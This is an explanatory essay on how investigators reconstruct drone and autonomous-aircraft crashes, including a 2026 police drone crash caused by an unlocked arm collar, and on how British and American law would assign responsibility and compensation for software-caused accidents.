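With good records, engineers can rerun the software's decision. They load the same software version and configuration on a test computer, feed in the recorded sensor values with the original timing, and compare the result with what happened in flight. If the software again registers a landing at 100 metres, they have reproduced the fault. They can then change one input at a time, such as replacing the false height with the true one. Investigators can therefore run the counterfactual test as an experiment, which they cannot do for a pilot's decision.

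The recorded sensor readings apply only until the software makes a different decision in the replay, because the aircraft would then have followed a different path. After that, engineers need a simulation of the aircraft, its sensors and the weather to generate new readings. The replay can show fairly reliably that a correct height would have prevented the engine from stopping, but any prediction of whether the aircraft would then have landed safely depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

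A replay can also fail to reproduce the fault if two parts of the program exchanged data in an unusual order during the flight, or if the log is missing a value that affected the decision. A normal result in the laboratory therefore does not rule out a software fault.

Investigators usually depend on the manufacturer for the software, the test equipment and sometimes the means to read the logs. In August 2022 an experienced pilot lost control of a DJI Mavic 3 in Bergen, Norway. The drone crashed through a third-floor window and slightly injured someone inside. SKYbrary reports that a fault in switching between two flight modes seemed to be involved, but that investigators could not establish the cause, partly because the manufacturer's technical help was inadequate and late.

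Even a helpful manufacturer has an interest in what the investigation finds, as General Atomics and Tekever did when they analysed their own crashes. Their engineers know the aircraft best and may well be right. Outsiders can check their findings only if they have the records and can repeat the replay, or if the wreckage provides independent evidence.

### When the software has learned its rule

Replay explains less when the decision comes from a trained component, such as a neural network that recognises people or landing sites in camera images. Engineers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting a large set of internal numbers until its answers are good enough. An investigator can find the line in conventional landing software that compares the height with one metre, but a neural network has no such line. Replaying the recorded image may therefore reproduce the wrong answer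 without revealing why.

If a network mistakes a pond for a flat landing site, investigators can still experiment by brightening the image, removing a reflection or shifting the camera angle to see when the output changes. If it changes when they remove the reflection, the reflection mattered for that image. They would need to test many more images to learn whether reflections are a general problem or whether the editing itself changed the output.

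The counterfactual test also becomes harder to apply. The training images may have included too few ponds, but to test this, engineers would have to add more and retrain the network. The new network would differ from the old one in many other ways, so a correct answer from it would be only weak evidence that the shortage of ponds caused the crash. Investigators would also need the network's exact internal numbers from the day of the crash and a record of its training data. If the network keeps learning in service, somebody has to save a copy before each flight, or the version that made the mistake may no longer exist.

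### The police drone crash of June 2026

When a part fails mechanically, investigators may be able to tell what happened from the wreckage alone. At about 4:23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a police drone, a DJI Matrice 300 weighing more than seven kilograms, was searching for suspects when it fell nearly 400 feet onto a residential road in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire. It hit nobody. The British news site UKNIP (2026) summarises the findings of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

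The Matrice 300's four motor arms fold for transport, and a twist-lock collar holds each one open. Three collars were still secure in the wreckage, but the fourth, at the rear right, had come away from its threaded fitting. DJI concluded that this arm had not been installed correctly and so folded in flight. The pilot had positioned the arms at the start of his shift but did not specifically check the locks again before this flight, and the police force's checklist did not require him to.

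Just over four minutes into the flight, a warning appeared to land and check the arm sleeves. The drone was about 355 metres from the pilot, who began to bring it back. Nine seconds later, further warnings appeared of a propulsion fault and the need for a forced landing, and the drone spun out of control. A faster response would not have brought it home, because it would have had to fly at about 39 metres a second (88 miles an hour) to reach him in those nine seconds. A locked collar would have prevented the crash, and a checklist item probably would have too, if the pilot had followed it.

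DJI analysed this crash too, but its conclusion depends less on trust because anyone who examines the wreckage can see the loose collar. The conclusion also matches evidence from two earlier crashes. After a crash in November 2021, the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 300* (2022) reported that three arms had broken away from the body with their collars still in place, while the fourth had broken at its hinge and its collar was loose. Another Matrice 300 lost control just after launch in Chester that month, and the AAIB (2022) again attributed the crash to an arm that appeared not to have been locked.

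Even this simple explanation could go under several headings in an accident table. One coder might enter "human error" because of the unlocked collar, another "procedures" because of the checklist, and a third "failure of the aircraft" because an arm folded. The counterfactual test supports the first two. An analyst using CAST would also ask why this force had still not added the locks to its checklist by 2026, after three similar crashes in 2021.

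UKNIP reports that after the crash, the force made it mandatory to check all the arms before take-off, with a second check whenever another pilot or observer is available. The National Police Chiefs' Council sent safety guidance to other forces that fly the same model. A design change might protect more users, since the warning in flight suggests that the drone could detect some sign of the loose arm. If that sign is present on the ground, the software could prevent the motors from starting, but if it appears only once the arm begins to move, the pilot still has to do the check.

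## Who answers in law when the aircraft decides

After the police drone fell in West Bridgford, the AAIB could explain why its arm had folded. If the drone had hit somebody, the AAIB could not have made the police pay compensation or prosecuted the pilot. Courts decide those matters, and regulators such as the FAA can impose some penalties themselves. The aircraft's owner may have to pay for a crash caused by a pilot's mistake, even if nobody deserves punishment.

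### Cause, payment and punishment

A person who wants compensation normally has to prove negligence, by showing it is more likely than not that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Some laws impose strict liability, which makes a particular party pay even if it was careful. The usual justification is that this party chose to run the risk, profits from it and can insure against it. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences generally also require a blameworthy state of mind.

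Neither the NTSB's finding of probable cause nor the FAA's suspension of a pilot's licence settled what anyone owed the boy injured at the Orlando drone show.

Safety investigators deliberately stay out of such disputes. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, says that the sole purpose of accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The Nogales pilot told investigators that he had been in a hurry, and the Orlando pilot said that another run through the checklist would have made the difference. Investigations exclude blame and liability because people are less likely to admit such things if their words may support a claim or a prosecution against them.

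American law bars the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, from trials for damages, but lawyers can use much of the factual material its investigators gather. English law is less strict, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to rely on an AAIB report. Two years later, the High Court refused to give Sussex Police a pilot's statements to the AAIB about the fatal Shoreham air show crash, but let them have film from the cockpit. A similar rule for software would protect an engineer's interview with investigators but not the aircraft's log, which an injured person may need because the manufacturer often controls the data.

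Investigators can also discuss causes more freely than a court. After the Nogales crash, they could recommend changing the lever without deciding whether its designer had been careless, a question that a court hearing a negligence claim against the designer would have to settle.

### Laws written around a pilot

British aviation law gives many duties to the pilot in command, who is called the commander on a commercial flight. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission, which independently recommends law reforms for England and Wales, concludes that the rules for unmanned aircraft are generally fit for purpose but need clarifying and adding to. The Commission's impact assessment (2026) puts more emphasis on the "gaps, uncertainties and barriers" that could hold back safe use of new aircraft. The Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator,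 asked for the review, which took three years.

One gap would arise if a court read "the pilot" in a rule to mean a person in the cockpit. The remote pilot would then escape the duty that the rule imposes, and nobody else would acquire it. The Law Commission would therefore define "pilot" and "pilot in command" to include the remote pilot wherever such rules apply to unmanned aircraft. It would also define "operator", the law's term for the operating company, to include the operator of an unmanned aircraft system.

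Under the present definition, which the Law Commission would keep, a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Anyone who watches an aircraft fly itself and can change its course at any time is a remote pilot. A supervisor who can only veto the machine's decisions is therefore as much a pilot in law as somebody moving a joystick. The advantage is that one identifiable person has the pilot's duties whenever a person can step in. But someone who is able to intervene may still have little chance of noticing a fault in time.

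The same question arises for fleets. British law does not specifically prohibit one person from piloting several aircraft, except in the "open" category of low-risk flights that need no prior approval. If the CAA authorises such fleets, the Law Commission wants the regulations to state that one person can be the remote pilot of all the aircraft at once. It proposes no maximum number and would let the CAA judge each application.

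Some people in the industry wanted a new legal role, the flight supervisor, for a person who oversees many aircraft. The Law Commission rejected this for now because it thought the role would be hard to distinguish from that of a remote pilot, which is sufficient. It also thought a new role would fit poorly with international rules, and that nobody yet has the experience to define it for every kind of flight.

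If the government allows aircraft to switch between piloted and autonomous flight, regulations will have to establish who is responsible before, during and after the switch. They should probably also cover lost links, since a pilot who loses the connection cannot intervene but has not agreed to hand over control.

The Law Commission would go further for remotely piloted air taxis, which take off vertically and carry up to ten people. Their pilots would need licences and have the commander's duties. They would be finally responsible in law for pre-flight checks, including checks that the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity are within limits, even if ground staff or technology carried them out. The Law Commission argues that making one person responsible promotes clarity and therefore safety.

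General Atomics blamed the YFQ-42A crash on an autopilot miscalculation involving weight and balance. If the error was in the software's arithmetic, a pilot with correct loading figures would have had no obvious way to find it. The Law Commission suggests guidance on how pilots can satisfy themselves that the checks are complete. That guidance would need to cover figures that pilots have to accept from a machine.

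### Flights that nobody can interrupt

For autonomous flights that need the CAA's approval but not full certification, the current rules require the operating company to allocate the remote pilot's duties to somebody. They include avoiding collisions, which a person who cannot intervene has no means of doing. The Law Commission would instead require the company to use an aircraft that can:

- stay within the limits and conditions of its approval
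- avoid crewed aircraft and break off a flight that may endanger others
- respect restricted airspace
- follow the company's procedures
- keep away from emergency operations unless it has permission to enter

Under the recommendation, the company would be legally responsible for its choice of drone, whereas now it has to name a person. A drone that could avoid collisions when the company bought it may lose that ability after a software update. The recommendation makes no exception for faults the company didn't know about, so the government would have to decide whether the final rule should include one. Without an exception, the company would break the rule as soon as it flew the faulty drone. If the rule required only reasonable care, the company could point to its tests and the manufacturer's assurances.

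The Law Commission makes no formal recommendation on who should take over the pilot's duties on autonomous passenger flights, because too much about these flights is unknown. In general, it thinks the operating company should take on those duties. The company could delegate the work but would remain legally responsible. A flight supervisor might be useful for arranging checks and safety briefings, but couldn't change the flight. The Commission doesn't expect regulators to approve the more advanced uses of AI in aviation for at least a decade.

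It helps investigators most clearly by requiring flight data recorders on all autonomous drones and air taxis. Air taxis with a remote pilot would also have to detect and record information about accidents and near-accidents. The requirement needs to specify both the device and what it stores, including the software version.

### Who pays in Britain

Under British law, someone on the ground injured by an aircraft does not normally have to prove that anyone was careless, because the aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for the damage. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline strictly liable to passengers. The Law Commission expects both arrangements to work for unmanned aircraft, although some of the people it consulted thought the minimum compensation for passengers might become too low.

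An owner who has paid compensation may want to recover the money from the manufacturer, and an injured person can sue the manufacturer directly. Either can allege negligence. An injured person can also use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes the producer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. The Act treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, so a manufacturer cannot defend an unsafe design by showing that the aircraft performed as designed.

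This Act does not deal well with software updates. It covers goods, but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts. A producer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, which could protect the maker of a drone whose landing software was sound at the factory and became dangerous only after an update. The Law Commission concluded that product liability needs review for AI and automation in every industry, and began a separate project on it in 2025.

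The error may also come from outside the aircraft. Drones flying beyond the pilot's sight will rely on traffic services for information about closed airspace and other drones. The Czech article *Dron havaruje kvůli chybným datům. Zaplatí škodu pilot, který nic nezavinil?* (Centrum.cz) reports the British lawyer Richard Ryan's criticism that the CAA's plan for these services divides the work among data providers without adequately addressing their liability to one another. An operating company could follow every procedure, crash because of outdated data and still face the victim's claim. It would then have to prove which provider was at fault, using records of what data it received and when.

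The Law Commission would deal with part of this problem by requiring drone traffic services to be able to cover their liabilities, and requiring a provider that uses another's data to have an agreement on how to divide liability. The European Union already requires such agreements, but as Centrum.cz points out, the requirement does not by itself determine who pays for a particular loss.

Neighbours may have complaints even when nothing crashes. Section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982* prevents them from suing for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft flies over at a reasonable height, if the aircraft complies with air navigation orders. Many of the rules that limit intrusion by drones are in other legislation, so a company could break them and keep its protection. The Law Commission would make the protection depend on obeying those rules too.

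### Offences and the government's response

Article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016 makes it a crime to break aviation safety rules in Britain. Prosecutions are rare, but the Law Commission wants to reform the article because it is complicated, has unclear defences and produces results that are hard to justify. Under it, the operating company and the pilot in command can be held responsible for somebody else's breach unless they prove that they exercised all due diligence. If "pilot in command" comes to include the remote pilot, a clear defence will be important to a supervisor whose aircraft breaks a rule because of its software.

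The Law Commission also wants to make it an offence to pilot an air taxi remotely while impaired by drink or drugs, or over an alcohol limit. Existing penalties for flying while unfit, for example from fatigue, would apply too. The current definition of hijacking requires a person on board who uses force or threats. The proposed definition would cover someone who seized control by hacking or from a control centre, and would apply from preparations for a flight until 24 hours after landing.

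Another proposal would make it an offence to deploy an automated system to send false information that endangers aircraft, even if the person who deployed it did not write the messages. The law can therefore attach guilt to the decision to deploy a machine. But this offence would require intent, so it would not apply to an engineer who released a faulty update by mistake.

The report was published on 20 May 2026, and the government was due to give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year. It appears that no interim response had been published by early December, about two weeks after the deadline. The CAA welcomed the report and promised to consider its recommendations in full, according to Solicitors Journal's *Law Commission proposes changes for drone safety*.

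A separate bill could make some of the changes easier. Challinor reports in *Headwinds ahead for airlines* that the Civil Aviation Bill has passed the House of Lords and reached the Commons. The government wants the bill to let the CAA make binding technical safety rules itself, and to restore powers to create and amend criminal penalties. According to RPC (2026), an opinion by the committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, more than 100 technical rules were waiting for changes, and officials could change only about ten a year. The committee accepted the government's options assessment but found that parts of its case lacked substantive evidence.

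### America's Part 108

Since 2016, the FAA's Part 107 has let companies fly drones of up to 55 pounds within the pilot's sight, and the remote pilot in command has been responsible for following the rules. Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need individual waivers. The proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine, and Part 107 would remain in force.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late, and the law gave it 16 months from that date, until 7 December 2026, to finish the rule. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the text was not yet public, so it may differ from the proposal in important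 ways.

National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes the proposal as a move from rules centred on the pilot to approval of whole organisations. The operating company would be responsible for managing safety, maintaining the aircraft and overseeing flights. It would appoint an operations supervisor to take charge of the operation, and flight coordinators to watch the aircraft and intervene where the system allowed it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains that flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites.

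Companies with smaller or less risky operations would need a permit. Others would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. Staff would not need individual pilot's licences, but the company would have to make sure they were competent. Certificate holders would also need a formal training programme and a safety management system. All companies would keep records of their flights, maintenance and training, and report accidents and certain failures to the FAA.

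There is a good case for not requiring a licence, since a conventional flying test shows little about how well somebody supervises 20 automatic deliveries. But a company under pressure to keep its drones flying would have a large part in deciding when its own staff were ready. General Atomics judged this badly at Nogales, where its pilot had not finished his conversion course. The FAA would need to test how staff handle faults, because a company's training records may show only that they attended.

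The most disputed part of the proposal would require manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some circumstances. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objects that drones should be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing. A rough calculation supports this objection. By the NTSB's rule of thumb for visibility, a drone one metre wide becomes reasonably visible at about 286 metres. An aeroplane at 100 knots covers that distance in less than six seconds, but FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. A pilot could therefore have a duty to yield to a drone they could not see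 in time.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that away from airports, few manned aircraft fly below 400 feet, that small drones have little room for heavy sensors, and that any pilot who fits a suitable transmitter keeps the right of way. This would probably prevent many collisions, but it shifts part of the cost of safe drone flights onto other users of the airspace. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

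The right-of-way rule would also affect who pays after a collision, because breaking a safety rule can be evidence of negligence. The pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would therefore start at a disadvantage in court. Part 108 would otherwise leave compensation to ordinary law, mainly state law. In most states, a person injured by a falling drone has to prove negligence or a defective product.

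Military aircraft come under different rules. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Showing that an aircraft performed as designed can therefore be part of a contractor's successful defence.

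### Too little blame, or too much

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for its design, and the user for how they use it. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, until neither can predict its behaviour. Blaming either would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame. Society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

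The argument does not apply to Watchkeeper, the Fire Scout or the Global Hawk, because their software followed rules that engineers had written and could have examined. It applies only in part to a neural network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Its developers may be unable to explain a particular answer, but they can measure how often the network is wrong and decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

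Manufacturers, companies and regulators choose whether to let an unpredictable aircraft fly. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people assign responsibility, not on the technology alone. A company that can't predict what its aircraft will do knows this, and is responsible for flying it anyway. English law treats keepers of dangerous animals in much the same way.

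This reply works well for compensation, because strict liability requires neither prediction nor control at the moment of the crash. It is less convincing for punishment. Suppose a programmer, a tester, a manager and a regulator all made reasonable decisions given what they knew, and together those decisions led to a death. The company could owe compensation although nobody deserved a conviction. That leaves a gap, but accidents that involve no learning machine can leave the same one.

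The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that the person nearest an accident takes the blame, which protects the technology and those who built it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the mistakes of the operators and pilots, although the design of the controls and automation had contributed to those mistakes.

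Case studies like these show that people can misplace blame in this way, but not how often they do. The unmanned aircraft accidents provide evidence on both sides. At Nogales, the NTSB's formal statement of cause named the pilot's failure but omitted the lever that made that failure so easy. After the second Watchkeeper crash, the inquiry put most of the direct responsibility on the design.

The Law Commission's wide definition of a remote pilot could create a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure, because a supervisor with a veto over 20 aircraft would have a pilot's duties for each of them. The supervisor wouldn't necessarily be at fault for every failure, though. A court could consider whether they had the information, training and time to prevent the crash, if the reformed offences allowed it. The American proposal has no remote pilot, but a flight coordinator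 would be just as convenient to blame.

### One faulty update under different rules

Suppose a company owns 60 delivery drones. The manufacturer releases an update to the drones' landing software, and the company installs it on the whole fleet after 100 successful test landings. On a rare kind of approach, the new version registers a landing while the drone is still in the air. One drone stops its motors 60 metres above a garden, falls for about three and a half seconds and breaks a woman's arm. A supervisor watching 20 drones could have ordered it to climb away but received no warning until the motors stopped.

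The table assumes that Britain has adopted the Law Commission's recommendations and the United States has adopted Part 108 as proposed.

| | Britain, if the supervisor can intervene | Britain, if nobody can intervene | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the flight? | The supervisor, as remote pilot, and the company | The company | The company, through its appointed staff |
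| Who pays the woman? | The company, as owner, without proof of fault | The company, as owner, without proof of fault | In most states, the company if she proves it was negligent, or the manufacturer if she proves negligence or a defect |
| Who might face a penalty? | The company or the supervisor, if either broke a safety rule and has no defence | The company, if it broke a safety rule and has no defence | The company, which the FAA could fine or stop from flying |
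| Who can investigate the cause? | The AAIB | The AAIB | The NTSB, which counts most broken bones as serious injuries |

The woman is better off in Britain, because she can collect from the company without knowing anything about the software. Suppose the company pays her £80,000 and shows that the manufacturer was careless. If their contract validly limits the manufacturer's liability to £20,000, the company or its insurer bears the other £60,000. An operating company therefore has good reason to check the liability limits in its software contract as carefully as the test results.

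The British supervisor would be legally responsible for the flight but should not be found at fault, because there was no warning and no time to react. That would change if the screen had shown contradictory height readings for two minutes and the supervisor had been trained to understand them. The case against the company would be much stronger if another drone had fallen in the same way that morning and the company had kept flying, as happened at Tolleson, where Amazon's second drone took off after the first had hit the crane.

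In the United States, the woman's lawyers would have to show that the update made the drone defective, or that 100 test landings were too few. They would need the manufacturer's test records and the drone's log for either claim. If the company had ignored a testing procedure in its own safety management system, that would help them prove negligence.

Suppose a neural network had mistaken a pond for the landing pad. The British owner would still have to pay, since strict liability doesn't depend on how the software reached its decision. The American claim would be harder to prove, because the lawyers could not point to a faulty line of code. They would have to show that the network made such mistakes too often, or that a safer design was available.
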